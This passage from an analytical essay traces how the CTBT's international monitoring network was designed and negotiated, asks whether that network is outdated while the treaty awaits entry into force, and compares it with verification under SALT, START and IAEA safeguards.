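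Telex lines explain much of this. Console gives their speed as 80 bits a second. At that rate, a line in use all day carries less than a megabyte, while a single sensor read 40 times a second, at three bytes a reading, produces about 10 megabytes a day. According to a later GSE report (Conference on Disarmament, 1984), a significant number of stations still made analog recordings, and the weather network was the only practical way to send data quickly from many remote sites.

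Politics held the design back too. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna recall in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* that the Soviet Union and its allies wanted to move in small steps. (All three worked at NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, and Ringdal was the GSE's scientific secretary throughout its existence.) In July 1986, after Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power, the Soviet ambassador suggested using waveforms much more. By March 1989 the GSE had agreed on a new design.

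The group tried out its ideas in three large experiments, the GSE Technical Tests, or GSETT.

| | GSETT-1 | GSETT-2 | GSETT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | October to December 1984 | April to June 1991 | January 1995 to February 2000 |
| Stations | 75 in 37 countries | 60 in 34 countries | 58 primary and 93 auxiliary (plan of August 1994) |
| Data sent | Measurements only | Measurements and segments of waveform | Continuous waveforms from primary stations, waveforms on request from auxiliary ones |
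| Data centers | Moscow, Stockholm, Arlington (Virginia) | Moscow, Stockholm, Arlington, Canberra | Arlington |

The 1991 test kept the measurements of 1984 and added waveforms for some of the signals. Console puts the traffic at 3.1 megabytes a day, compared with 36 gigabytes a day in the present system. The test also kept the idea of several centers. Having one in Moscow and one in Arlington presumably made the arrangement easier for both sides to accept. But North and Stead report in *The GSETT-3 Experiment and the Prototype International Data Center* that reconciling the output of four centers proved very complex, and the group concluded that a single center would be better.

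For GSETT-3 the experts dropped the extra centers and stopped relying on measurements made at each station. By then political change had removed the old objections to sending continuous waveforms, so the center in Arlington could process the raw recordings itself. The 1978 idea of requesting waveforms survived in the auxiliary stations, which analysts use to refine the locations of events that the primary stations have already found.

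Ringdal and colleagues write that the principal design of 1978 became the basis of the treaty's monitoring system. This is broadly right, because both use a selected set of stations, process the data in common, and leave the final judgment to governments. But by 1995 the group had replaced nearly everything else in the design. It changed the data exchange soon after the political obstacle disappeared, and didn't need a treaty amendment because no treaty existed yet. The timing suggests that sunk investment in the earlier design was not holding the group back.

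The long wait also let the experts use a better kind of station. From 1979 NORSAR experimented with small arrays, which are groups of seismometers within a few kilometers of each other. A wave reaches them at slightly different times, and a computer can work out its direction from the delays. The gap between the arrivals of a fast wave and a slower one gives the distance. One array can therefore locate an event, which previously took several stations around it. With only six sensors, the Norwegian scientists got locations that typically differed by 30 kilometers from those of the whole Nordic network, whose own error was often 10 to 30 kilometers. A treaty based on the 1978 stations would have had few such arrays, at least at the start.

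### From the experiment to the treaty

In December 1993 the conference decided that negotiators should take the GSE's work into account. Negotiations began in January 1994, and in March the group presented its plan for GSETT-3, the last of the three designs. This design therefore took shape alongside the talks, and one of its stated aims was a system that could adapt to whatever the negotiators required.

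Some of the people involved in the earlier technical work also took part in the negotiations. Peter Marshall, a British seismologist who had belonged to the Group of Scientific Experts (GSE) since 1976, coordinated the negotiations on the monitoring network. Ralph Alewine, who came from the American research agency that had paid for much of the Norwegian array work, coordinated those on the data center.

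The treaty provides for 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations, compared with 58 and 93 in the GSE's plan of August 1994. The total rose from 151 to 170, but the number of primary stations, which send continuous data, fell by eight. Cost is a likely reason. Johnson notes that most auxiliary stations already belonged to national or academic networks and that national sources would fund most of them wholly or partly. According to Ringdal and colleagues, negotiators chose the 50 primary stations largely from those taking part in GSETT-3.

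Diplomacy accounts for some of the rest. The GSE proposed 128 auxiliary stations, and by late 1995 Marshall thought he had agreement on 119 of them. China then asked for an extra underwater listening station north of Norway, which Russia would not accept. During a break in the meeting, the Norwegian delegates thought of Jan Mayen, an island where a seismometer can detect sound waves that reach the shore through the ocean. Both sides accepted it as the 120th auxiliary station. India, which opposed the final text, refused to have any stations on its territory listed, so the treaty leaves the details of four facilities "to be determined".

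The Arlington center was the prototype for the one the treaty set up in Vienna, and its engineers rebuilt it while it was running. In October 1994, a magnitude 8.2 earthquake near the Kuril Islands exposed a scaling problem in the program that grouped signals into events, and the engineers replaced it in March 1996. The center started with only seismic data, and its staff added underwater sound and radioactivity data in 1996 and infrasound in 1998. By the time the Vienna center took over on February 20, 2000, Arlington's bulletins had listed 99,212 events, or about 53 a day.

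The prototype data centre in Arlington delivered its software to Vienna in a series of releases that ended early in 2002. The data format carried over as well. North and Stead list a message format that the prototype adopted in 1998 under two names, GSE2.1 and IMS1.0, the second taken from the treaty's International Monitoring System. The software was still far from finished in 2000, when human analysts rejected about half of the events it proposed and added roughly a tenth of the events in the final bulletins.

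The prototype did not settle how much the center should tell governments. The United States, the only country that had run such a center, wanted it to list events and leave all interpretation to the member states. Most other delegations objected that only a few countries could analyze so much data themselves. In early 1996 Alewine circulated three options and presented the one closest to the American position as the cheapest. Other negotiators replied that it would be the most expensive for any country that had to do the analysis at home. Germany was the first Western ally to side with them, and in May the United States accepted a compromise. The center would use agreed criteria to screen out events that looked natural and would give extra help on request, but governments would still decide whether anyone had broken the treaty.

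The seismic network and the data center are therefore clear examples of a design that carried over into a treaty. They do not meet the conditions for lock-in, because there is little sign that the parties wanted a different network or center and could not have it. On the one feature the parties seriously disputed, the majority got most of what it asked for, even though the prototype's operator had preferred something else.

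### Why the treaty has four monitoring technologies

A comprehensive ban also covers tests in the air, under water and in space, which seismometers may miss. In 1994 the negotiators considered seven technologies.

| Technology | What it detects | Positions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic | Waves in the ground | General support | 170 stations |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and gases | General support, but Russia wanted fewer stations and China opposed gas sensors | 80 stations, 40 of them with gas sensors |
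| Hydroacoustic | Sound in the ocean | General support | 11 stations |
| Infrasound | Very low-frequency sound in the air | Most in favor, China and Pakistan against | 60 stations |
| Satellites | Explosions in space and the upper atmosphere, activity at test sites | China and Pakistan in favor, most others against | Left out |
| Electromagnetic-pulse sensors on the ground | The burst of radio energy from an explosion | China and Pakistan in favor, some interest elsewhere | Left out |
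| Optical sensors on the ground | The flash | Little interest | Left out |

The GSE's mandate had given seismology a long head start. Ringdal and colleagues say that countries had shared little knowledge of the other methods, so Marshall's experts first had to establish what each could do. Yet the U.S. Department of Energy's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Research and Development Plans and Accomplishments*, a 1998 brochure, says that all four methods were chosen partly because they were mature. Both can be true if a few governments had used the methods for years without telling others much about them. Norway, for example, had hosted an infrasound station in the late 1960s as part of intelligence cooperation with the United States, and the public learned of it only in 1997. The prototype center did not receive continuous infrasound data until November 1995, when the talks were almost two years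 old.

China argued for satellites and electromagnetic-pulse sensors, both of which its delegates considered essential for detecting explosions in space or at high altitude. They said that about 60 pulse sensors on the ground would be fairly cheap, precise and quick, and thought these would make infrasound unnecessary. Other experts worried that lightning would set off the pulse sensors. China replied that software could distinguish lightning from explosions, but the experts doubted it.

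Most delegations opposed a dedicated satellite system, mainly because they thought it would be prohibitively expensive. They also thought the treaty organization could get what it needed from national and commercial satellites. Relying on those satellites suited countries that had good ones better than countries that didn't, because a government can decide which of its own images to release. Ringdal and colleagues add that satellite pictures were not generally available at the time and had limited coverage and resolution. China gave way on satellites in 1996, and both it and Pakistan then dropped their objections to infrasound.

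Cost also shaped the networks that were included in the treaty. Negotiators first favored 16 hydroacoustic stations but cut the number to 11 because of their cost. Russia argued that violations would be rare, so keeping three specially equipped aircraft ready would be cheaper than running a full radionuclide network permanently. Others worried about who would own and fly the aircraft, and Russia dropped the idea as part of a wider bargain. China said that gas sensors would be expensive to add and would help with underground or underwater tests only if placed very close to them. Every other delegation in the expert group disagreed, since such gases can leak from an underground test and show that it was nuclear. China eventually accepted sensors at half of the stations.

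The absence of satellites probably fails the first condition for lock-in, because most governments would have balked at the price of a satellite network even if they had been starting afresh. The GSE's narrow mandate alone does not explain the absence. No comparable group had spent twenty years building a shared understanding of satellites, but the same was true of infrasound and hydroacoustics, which still became part of the system.

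Russia had suggested keeping the choice of methods open by starting with a basic system and adding new methods as they became available. Many non-aligned governments came to support this, but France, Britain and the United States objected that it would commit them to verification without limits. The final treaty does allow changes to the technologies once it is in force.

### A 1-kiloton network and a zero-yield ban

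Marshall's experts prepared six options for the network, based on explosions of 100 tons, 1 kiloton and 5 kilotons. The negotiators settled on 1 kiloton because they wanted to keep the cost manageable and the scientists were confident that the four technologies together would in practice detect much smaller explosions. The aim for radionuclide monitoring was a 90 percent chance of detecting a 1-kiloton explosion within 14 days. Some delegates feared that the nuclear powers would treat 1 kiloton as permission to conduct smaller tests, and Marshall had to stress that the figure was a basis for design and had nothing to do with what the treaty would allow.

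At the same time, the five recognized nuclear powers were privately discussing exemptions for hydronuclear experiments, which release only a small amount of nuclear energy. According to Johnson, the United States wanted to allow yields equivalent to 1.8 kilograms of TNT, Britain about 45 kilograms, Russia 10 tons and France 100 to 300 tons. China stayed out of the bargaining, but others expected it to want about 500 tons if there was any limit.

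These positions ranged from less than 1/500,000 of a kiloton to half a kiloton, whereas they should have clustered around 1 kiloton if the network had determined them. The American figure came from a safety standard for warheads, under which an accidental blow must have less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a larger nuclear yield. France wanted a higher limit because it had not yet perfected its computer simulations. The Clinton administration considered a treaty with a 1-kiloton threshold in 1993, but decided against it before the network's designers chose their baseline.

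The private talks produced no agreement, and in mid-1995 some American officials proposed a limit of 500 tons. Meanwhile President Jacques Chirac had announced that France would resume testing in the Pacific, which set off protests and boycotts of French goods in many countries. On August 4 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, reported that tests below a kiloton would do little for the safety of existing weapons. France declared its support for a complete ban on August 10, and President Bill Clinton committed the United States to "a true zero yield ban" the next day. Britain followed in September, and China and Russia had formally accepted the zero-yield ban by May 1996.

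French diplomats have claimed credit for this breakthrough. Johnson gives more of the credit to the public reaction and to scientists and campaigners in the United States, though her account calls for some caution because she coordinated Greenpeace's test-ban campaign until 1992. However, neither explanation depends on how small an explosion the network could detect.

Both sides of the argument over hydronuclear experiments cited the difficulty of verification. In 1994 supporters said that a ban on the experiments would be too hard to check. From early 1995 opponents said that allowing them would make every suspicion harder to resolve, because preparations for a permitted experiment at a test site could look just like preparations for a forbidden test. The opponents' argument seems stronger. Under a threshold, inspectors have to estimate the size of an explosion, which had caused persistent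 trouble with the magnitude limit proposed in 1960, whereas under a zero limit they need to show only that an explosion was nuclear. However, a zero limit does not make it easier to detect a test that is too small to register.

The American government apparently did not expect the international network to monitor the whole ban. Clinton attached conditions to his decision, including further research on monitoring and continued spending on intelligence about other countries' nuclear programs. The negotiators also did not redesign the network to detect smaller explosions.

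The negotiators did make one late change, in which a treaty term apparently altered the network's design, the reverse of what lock-in would predict. In January 1996, when the list of stations seemed nearly final, Russia asked for extra monitoring at the main test sites. It argued that its own site on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya, near sensitive Norwegian arrays, was monitored more closely than the American site in Nevada. Russian officials later explained that the zero-yield decision had changed what they needed from the network, because they now wanted to be sure that no nuclear power was secretly testing below a kiloton. China objected that the network already monitored its site at Lop Nor more closely than the global average. The United States brokered a compromise that added a primary array in Nevada, about 250 kilometers from the test site, and upgraded an auxiliary station in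 Kazakhstan, near the Chinese border, to primary. Two other primary stations became auxiliary, which kept the number of primary stations at 50.

The negotiators decided the scope of the ban largely independently of what the network could detect, although decades of seismology probably made the decision easier. In 1963, doubts about monitoring were a serious obstacle to any underground ban. By 1994, most delegations believed that a network they could afford would detect tests of military importance, which may have left them free to argue about smaller tests on other grounds. Nobody can say whether they would still have chosen a zero-yield ban if the best available network had missed everything below 20 kilotons.

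Opponents did resist one proposal on grounds of verification. Germany and Sweden wanted the treaty to forbid preparations for tests as well as tests themselves. France, Russia, Britain, the United States and Australia replied that preparations would be difficult to define and to distinguish from legitimate work, and that checking for them would make verification much more expensive and complicated. The network could not have detected preparations, because all four of its technologies register an explosion only after it has happened. Iran made a simpler proposal to close the known test sites and destroy their equipment. This would have avoided most of the difficulty over definitions, but the nuclear powers rejected it too. The United States, speaking for them, said that the sites were also research laboratories.

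## Has the test-ban network gone out of date while the treaty waits to enter into force?

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996 and is still not in force. It needs ratification by 44 named states, which took part in the last round of negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. Nine of those ratifications are missing. *The CTBT at 25 and Beyond* (Giovannini, 2021) lists China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and the United States as not having ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Tonga became the 179th state to ratify in July 2026, according to *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026), but it is not one of the 44.

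A Preparatory Commission of all 187 signatories has built most of the International Monitoring System and runs it provisionally. The commission and its staff in Vienna are usually called the CTBTO, the name of the future treaty organization. The system's first stations are more than 25 years old. Whether the system has gone out of date depends largely on which parts the treaty fixes and which parts engineers can replace without an amendment.

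### The rules for changing the network

Article IV of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty names the four monitoring technologies (seismic, radionuclide, hydroacoustic and infrasound). A protocol gives the number of stations for each, and an annex lists each station. Operational manuals contain the technical requirements for equipment. The procedure for a change depends on which of these texts it affects.

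| Change | Procedure once the treaty is in force | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or removing a monitoring technology | Formal amendment | Any party |
| Rules for on-site inspections in the protocol | Formal amendment | Any party |
| Number of stations for an existing technology, or a station's location or type | Simplified procedure | A state directly affected, or more than a third of the parties voting |
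| Technical requirements in the manuals | Vote of the 51-member Executive Council | 18 council members |

A formal amendment is hard to get. Most parties must first agree to hold an amendment conference. A majority of all parties must then vote in favor, with none against, and every state that voted in favor must ratify the result. According to an analysis on the Federation of American Scientists website, this gives each party two vetoes, because it can vote no or vote yes and then fail to ratify. The analysis explains the rule as a way to avoid amendments that bind some members and not others.

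The simplified procedure is much faster. The Executive Council has 90 days to make a recommendation, and a change it supports passes if no party objects within another 90 days. If a party objects, the proposal goes to the annual conference, where two-thirds of those voting can adopt it. The parties could therefore add a seismic station in about six months if the host country agreed.

Article IV also commits the parties to study other methods, such as satellite and electromagnetic-pulse monitoring, both of which China had wanted during the negotiations. But adopting either would take a formal amendment, which a single government could block.

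The text published by the CTBTO allows amendments only "after the entry into force of this Treaty", and the simplified procedure needs an Executive Council and a Conference of the States Parties, which will not exist until then. In the meantime, the Preparatory Commission can revise the technical requirements in the manuals if the signatories reach consensus, because it writes the manuals as drafts for the first conference to approve.

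The freeze even covers an upgrade the negotiators planned. Under the protocol, 40 of the 80 radionuclide stations must be able to measure radioactive noble gases when the treaty enters into force, and the conference is to decide on a plan for the others at its first regular annual session. The conference cannot make that decision until the same nine states ratify the treaty.

Giovannini concludes that nobody can make technical changes to the system's design at this stage. This is true of the lists of technologies and stations, but it is too broad for the equipment.

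### What engineers have replaced

The CTBTO certifies a station after checking that it meets the technical requirements. The number of certified facilities rose from 3 in October 2000 to 264 in February 2011, according to the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a technical assessment for the US government. Progress has been slower since then, and by February 2026 the CTBTO had certified 307 of the planned 337 stations and laboratories, or 91 percent.

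Some of the remaining sites are logistically difficult. In October 2026, the CTBTO certified the last infrasound station the United States had promised, at Palmer Station in Antarctica. University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system* (2026) describes how engineers shipped in about eight tons of instruments and supplies and ran the station on solar power and batteries, using half the power of other sites. Other sites face political obstacles, including the four facilities whose details the treaty leaves open because of India's objections.

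Noble-gas monitoring has improved the most. The method was still new in the 1990s, and one prototype technology existed when the CTBTO began an international trial in 1999. By 2012, three companies made equipment that met or exceeded the requirements, according to the National Research Council. A more sensitive generation is now in certified operation at four stations, and the CTBTO plans to install three other new types. The treaty made these improvements fairly easy by naming the gases to detect and leaving the instrument to be specified in the manuals.

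Coverage is still incomplete, though. CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) reports that 292 of the 321 stations were certified in June 2025, but only 26 of the 40 noble-gas systems were.

Communications and data processing have also changed, though less visibly. The communications network is in its third generation. Since late 2018 the data center has been rebuilding its software for seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound data, starting from programs that the US government donated. In 2024 it introduced new software for analyzing radionuclide data. Infrasound also needed new methods, because its automatic processing used techniques from seismology and at times produced so many false alarms that the center switched it off.

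North Korea's first nuclear tests, in 2006 and 2009, exposed a more serious weakness. The center screens out likely earthquakes partly by comparing seismic waves that travel along the Earth's surface with those that travel through its interior, a long-established method. This test came close to screening out both explosions as well. The CTBTO adopted a revised rule in 2010. If a similar error had been in the treaty text, it could not have been corrected until the treaty entered into force.

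Equipment on the seabed is harder to replace. A tsunami destroyed the hydroacoustic station off Chile in 2010. CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired* (2026) reports that repairs to another station gave the system full hydroacoustic coverage for the first time, thirty years after the treaty opened for signature. Engineers have tested a latch that would let them disconnect one underwater unit without disturbing the others.

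The network is expensive to maintain. The CTBTO puts its total budget for 1997 to 2025 at about $3,146 million. Around 80 percent of that went to verification, including $558 million for installing and upgrading stations. Other verification work, such as operating stations and processing data, therefore cost nearly $2 billion, or about $3.50 for every dollar spent on installation and upgrades. Giovannini writes that early estimates for the whole network were around $80 million.

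The stations are also offline more than they should be. They are required to be online 98 percent of the time, according to the University of Alaska Fairbanks. In 2024 the infrasound stations averaged 97.5 percent, but the primary seismic stations averaged 88 percent and the auxiliary ones 84 percent. Host countries themselves pay to run the auxiliary stations, which may explain part of the difference. In August 2026, The Brussels Times reported in *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* that funding problems were threatening the monitoring effort. A shortage of money could make the network obsolete even where the rules let engineers replace everything.

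### Designed and measured capability

The designers planned for explosions of 1 kiloton. The National Research Council's estimates show that the network does better than this in most places.

| Where the explosion happens | Estimated capability |
|---|---|
| Underground, anywhere | 90% chance of detecting magnitude 3.8, or about 220 to 560 tons |
| Underground in Asia, Europe or North Africa | 90% chance of detecting magnitude 3.4, or about 90 to 220 tons |
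| In the atmosphere, from radioactive particles | Average 97% chance of detecting 1 kiloton within 14 days, with 79 stations |
| In the atmosphere, from infrasound | 1 kiloton over 80% of the earth's surface with 42 stations, and over 90 to 95% with all 60 |
| Under water | 10 tons or less everywhere, and under 1 ton in most of the oceans |

The seismic figures come from late 2007, when only 38 of the 50 primary stations were sending data. The council expected the other 12, once they were sending data, to lower the minimum detectable magnitude by 0.1 or 0.2 in Asia and much of Africa.

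Each magnitude in the table corresponds to a range of yields because geology affects how well seismic waves travel. For small explosions, the council used M = 4.45 + log Y where they travel well, as in most of Russia and much of China, and M = 4.05 + log Y where they travel poorly, as in Iran. At magnitude 3.8, the first formula gives a yield of about 0.22 kilotons and the second about 0.56 kilotons. Formulas for larger tests use 0.75 log Y, which assumes that testers bury bigger explosions deeper. The council dropped that assumption for small explosions, which gives higher and therefore more cautious estimates of yield.

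In February 2026 Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, said the system could identify events consistent with a nuclear test down to about 500 tonnes. The network probably has not declined, although this looks worse than the council's best figures. Floyd gave one number for the whole world, and it is close to the council's 560 tons for regions where waves travel poorly. Identifying an event as consistent with a nuclear test also usually takes a stronger signal than detecting it.

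North Korea has conducted the only declared nuclear tests since the network began operating, and the network detected all six. The 2006 test had a magnitude of 4.1, and 22 stations helped locate it to within an area of 880 square kilometers. For the much larger 2017 test, at magnitude 6.1, 189 stations helped narrow the area to 109 square kilometers. An on-site inspection may cover at most 1,000 square kilometers, so even the 2006 area was just small enough to inspect. But these tests were a fairly easy case, since North Korea announced them and made no apparent attempt to hide them.

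### Satellites and seismic stations outside the network

The treaty lets a government base an inspection request on evidence from outside the network, including its own satellites, aircraft or seismometers, as long as it collected the information lawfully. The United States has put sensors on its GPS and early-warning satellites to detect the flash, electromagnetic pulse and radiation of nuclear explosions. The National Research Council rates American monitoring as better overall than the international network, but most of the American monitoring is classified, which limits its use in diplomacy. The international data are useful partly because every signatory can see them.

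Commercial satellites have made imagery easier to obtain since 1996, when most negotiators thought a satellite network too expensive. Giovannini says satellite images are now cheap and available everywhere, and warns that national systems may make the international one redundant. Images can show digging, new buildings or collapsed ground at a test site, but they are much less useful for determining whether an underground explosion occurred or how large it was.

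Additional seismometers probably matter more for detecting small underground tests. Traditional monitoring relied on waves recorded more than about 1,600 kilometers away, which pass through the deep earth and are easy to interpret. Nearer stations pick up much weaker events, but the waves they record have traveled through the complicated rock of the crust, so seismologists have to calibrate each region before relying on them. This calibration improved a lot after the 1990s. The National Research Council put the threshold for regional monitoring in places of interest to the United States at about 20 tons, compared with about 200 tons for distant monitoring. An explosion releases a larger share of its energy in the fastest waves than an earthquake does, so one or two nearby stations can sometimes tell them apart.

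Earthquake agencies and universities already run thousands of suitable seismic stations outside the network, and many publish their data almost immediately. Seismologists used such stations to locate the North Korean tests of 2006 and 2009 more accurately. Few of these stations have the tamper protections that the CTBTO requires, so a government accused of testing could more easily dispute their records.

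The treaty allows some of this data to be used without enlarging the network. The treaty organization's staff can certify a national station as a "cooperating national facility" at a party's request and expense. The data center then requests the station's records if a party asks for them to help clarify an event or consider an inspection. The CTBTO's software already lets national data centers combine CTBTO data with data from local stations. The list of 170 seismic stations therefore limits what the CTBTO's data center routinely processes more than it limits what governments can know.

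### The events of June 22, 2020

On February 6, 2026, Thomas DiNanno, a US undersecretary of state, accused China of secretly carrying out a nuclear test on June 22, 2020. *Nuclear Weapons Test Monitor Finds No Evidence for US Claim* also quotes him as saying that China had prepared for tests "with designated yields in the hundreds of tons". He said China had hidden its activity by decoupling, which means muffling an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. This method had alarmed American scientists in 1959.

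The CTBTO responded the same day, stating that its system had not detected any event "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion" on the date of the alleged test, and that later analysis had not changed this (CTBTO, 2026). Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* reports that on February 17, Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw put the explosion at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time and its magnitude at about 2.75.

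Floyd then issued a second statement, which said that the network had in fact recorded two very small seismic events at 9:18, 12 seconds apart, and gave their approximate locations. Both were far below the level of 500 tonnes, so CTBTO (2026) concluded that "with this data alone, it is not possible to assess the cause". The two statements are compatible only if the first meant that analysts had not recognized an explosion, because a signal of unknown cause could still have come from one.

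Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) identifies PS23 in Kazakhstan as the station that recorded the events. This appears to be the station near the Chinese border that negotiators upgraded to primary in 1996. If so, the main public evidence in the case came from a station that gained its primary status through a late political bargain over the network.

The American account is at least arithmetically possible. With the National Research Council's formula for western China, magnitude 2.75 gives log Y = −1.70, or about 20 tons for an explosion in firm contact with the rock. If a cavity reduced the apparent yield tenfold, as the Berkner panel thought likely in 1959, the true yield would have been about 200 tons, which fits DiNanno's "hundreds".

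An ordinary earthquake could also have produced a signal of this size. The council counts about 21 seismic events a day worldwide above magnitude 4, and about ten times as many for each one-unit drop in magnitude, which implies roughly 370 a day above magnitude 2.75. The pair of signals is also inconclusive because, as Law in Action's *Can it Be An Earthquake?* notes, earthquakes can produce two closely spaced jolts, as can an explosion followed by the collapse of its cavity.

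The CTBTO's published coordinates for the two events are about 59 kilometers apart. This distance is weak evidence against a test. An explosion and the collapse of its own cavity would happen in the same place, but the locations of such weak events are probably very uncertain, given that even the far stronger North Korean test of 2006 had a location uncertainty of 880 square kilometers. An outside seismologist told NPR (2026) that nobody could really confirm or deny a test at this point.

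China rejected the accusation as "completely groundless". Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own testing, and urged it to recommit to the moratorium among the five recognized nuclear powers. China has signed the treaty but not ratified it, and says its last test was in 1996.

If the treaty had been in force in 2020, the United States could have demanded an explanation from China, which would have had to give one within 48 hours. The United States could also have asked for an inspection, which needs 30 of the 51 votes on the Executive Council. Some experts doubt that a government could get that many. An inspection area may not extend more than 50 kilometers in any direction, which is too small to include both published locations, so the council would have needed a better location from other stations.

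Timing would have mattered even more. The National Research Council expected inspectors to have a good chance of finding noble gases within about 150 days of a 1-kiloton explosion. The American accusation came more than five and a half years after the event. Argon-37, one of the two gases inspectors look for, has a half-life of 35 days and would have gone through nearly sixty half-lives by then. Drilling could still have reached longer-lived debris, but only if somebody knew quite precisely where to drill.

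The CTBTO still prepares for inspections that it can't yet carry out. It has a list of about 240 trained stand-in inspectors. Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026) reports that about 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part in a field exercise in Namibia in November 2026.

The dispute illustrates a limit that the negotiators accepted when they combined a zero-yield ban with a network designed to detect explosions of 1 kiloton. Better sensors would detect smaller explosions but could never detect every banned one, since the ban also covers explosions equivalent to a few kilograms of TNT. They would also pick up many more small earthquakes, which analysts would have to identify.

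### Is the network locked in?

The treaty's exclusion of satellites, the usual example of a technology it has kept out, is weaker evidence that the network is out of date than it seems. Governments can already use cheap satellite images. Dedicated sensors for detecting explosions from space were still very expensive in 2012, according to the National Research Council. Both the images and the sensors would have been unlikely to explain two faint underground signals in 2020.

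The auxiliary seismic stations are a better candidate for lock-in. They record continuously, but under the protocol they send data to the center only on request, an arrangement that dates from the telex lines of the 1970s. The National Research Council thought that adding their data to the automatic system would be technically straightforward and would improve monitoring. It described the obstacle as political, because the treaty specifies data on request and the host countries pay for the stations. A better method was therefore available, which is the first condition for lock-in. It is doubtful that the signatories wanted it, since the council saw no sign that they were considering the change. They had some reason to hesitate, because a more sensitive network would find more events that nobody could identify, and the CTBTO might have to take over the cost of maintaining 120 more stations.

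Changes like these face two legal barriers. The first is the requirement for 44 ratifications, a political term unrelated to the choice of instruments, which currently blocks every change to the protocol, however minor. The second is the need for unanimity, which would continue after entry into force but apply only to the list of technologies and the rules for inspections. The negotiators created this second barrier by writing the four technologies into the treaty, when they could have left them to the protocol's annexes or a manual. If the nine remaining states ratified, the parties could soon move stations or make the auxiliary data continuous, but a single objection could still block the addition of satellites.

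Giovannini suggests running the network as an independent observatory, separate from the treaty, until the treaty enters into force. The observatory could then adopt new technologies more freely. She admits that this might weaken the treaty's standing and leave the observatory under the control of rich countries. It would also do little to resolve disputes like the one over June 2020, because an observatory could add stations near a test site but would have no right to send inspectors there.

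## What do other arms control treaties show about verification methods fixed early?

Scientists spent about twenty years designing a monitoring network specifically for the test ban. Negotiators of other arms control treaties have more often started with existing instruments and inspection practices, and then had to decide what limits these could support. Lock-in should be at least as likely in those cases, because nobody chose the instruments with a treaty in mind.

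### Counting launchers in 1972

The United States and the Soviet Union began the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks in 1969 and reached two agreements by May 1972. One, usually called SALT I, barred both sides from starting to build new launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles. Each side checked compliance only with national technical means, intelligence tools such as satellites (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, 2026). Baker writes that the Soviet Union had rejected inspections because it feared espionage.

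Most of these launchers were silos, which are large, slow to build and visible in satellite photographs. The photographs do not show how many warheads a missile carries, which mattered once a new technology, the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle (MIRV), let one missile deliver several warheads to different targets. The satellite count would be a thousand launchers whether each missile carried one warhead or ten. As MIRVs spread, the number of launchers became a worse proxy for destructive power.

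The history of the talks suggests that the agreement's limits depended more on what the two governments wanted than on what satellites could monitor. The United States began deploying MIRVs in 1970, while the Soviet Union did not flight-test one until 1973. In 1970 American negotiators proposed a ban on testing and deploying MIRVs, which would have stopped Soviet engineers before they mastered the technology. The proposal also required on-site inspections, which the Americans had good reason to expect Moscow to refuse. Soviet negotiators proposed a ban on producing and deploying MIRVs that still allowed tests, so their engineers could have caught up. Neither government seems to have wanted a ban badly enough to offer terms the other could accept.

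SALT II limited MIRVs, though it too relied only on national technical means for verification. The two governments signed it in 1979 and never brought it into force, but both said they would observe it. It allowed each side 1,200 launchers for ballistic missiles with MIRVs, of which 820 could be for land-based intercontinental missiles. Neither side could see inside the other's missiles, so the parties agreed to count every missile of a type that either had flight-tested with MIRVs as if it carried them. Radar and other sensors can follow flight tests from a distance. A limit of this kind was therefore possible without inspectors, although it took seven years to negotiate and might have been harder to apply in 1972.

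The warheads themselves were not limited until START I, signed in 1991, which allowed each side 6,000. Mayhew and colleagues describe a 74-page inspection protocol, by far the most detailed up to that time. The parties still mostly counted warheads by assigning a fixed number to each type of missile. Under New START, signed in 2010, inspectors counted the warheads on individual missiles, which the host country had opened and draped with a soft cover to hide the details. The earlier choice to limit launchers thus did not stop governments from adopting a more exact unit as they allowed inspectors closer.

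SALT I may meet the first of the three conditions for lock-in, because a better limit was probably available in 1972. It fails the second, because the parties did not want that limit. The third is also doubtful. The Soviet refusal of inspections restricted the terms on offer, but it was a political position unrelated to any earlier choice of equipment.

New START contains a small example of a verification method that was kept after it was no longer needed. Under START I, each side had shared telemetry, the measurements a missile transmits during a test flight, partly to show how many warheads a new type could carry. Direct counting of warheads under New START made this unnecessary. According to Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator, whose account Baker cites, some senators still insisted on telemetry because it had been so important to the success of START I. The parties kept it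 alongside the better method, which took some effort but did not require them to give up any treaty term.

### Safeguards built around declared sites

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not using civilian nuclear material to make them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires its members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards, but leaves the details to an agreement between each state and the agency. These are now called comprehensive safeguards agreements, and a committee of the agency's governing board negotiated a single template for them in the early 1970s.

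The resulting system works much like an audit. A government declares its sites that hold nuclear material, with exceptions such as uranium mines, and reports how much is at each one. Inspectors count and weigh containers, take samples, and leave seals and cameras behind. They aim to detect the loss of enough material for one weapon, which the agency puts at 8 kilograms for plutonium, before anyone could build the weapon. To do this, they visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. Baker finds no case in about fifty years in which a state tried to divert that much material from a site under these safeguards.

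But the template was designed for known sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, governments learned that Iraq had come close to making a nuclear weapon in secret facilities, some in buildings next to the ones inspectors were visiting. Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret facilities under the same kind of agreement without the agency noticing.

Baker collects four explanations from experts for why the negotiators left this gap, though he warns that the experts cite little evidence for them:

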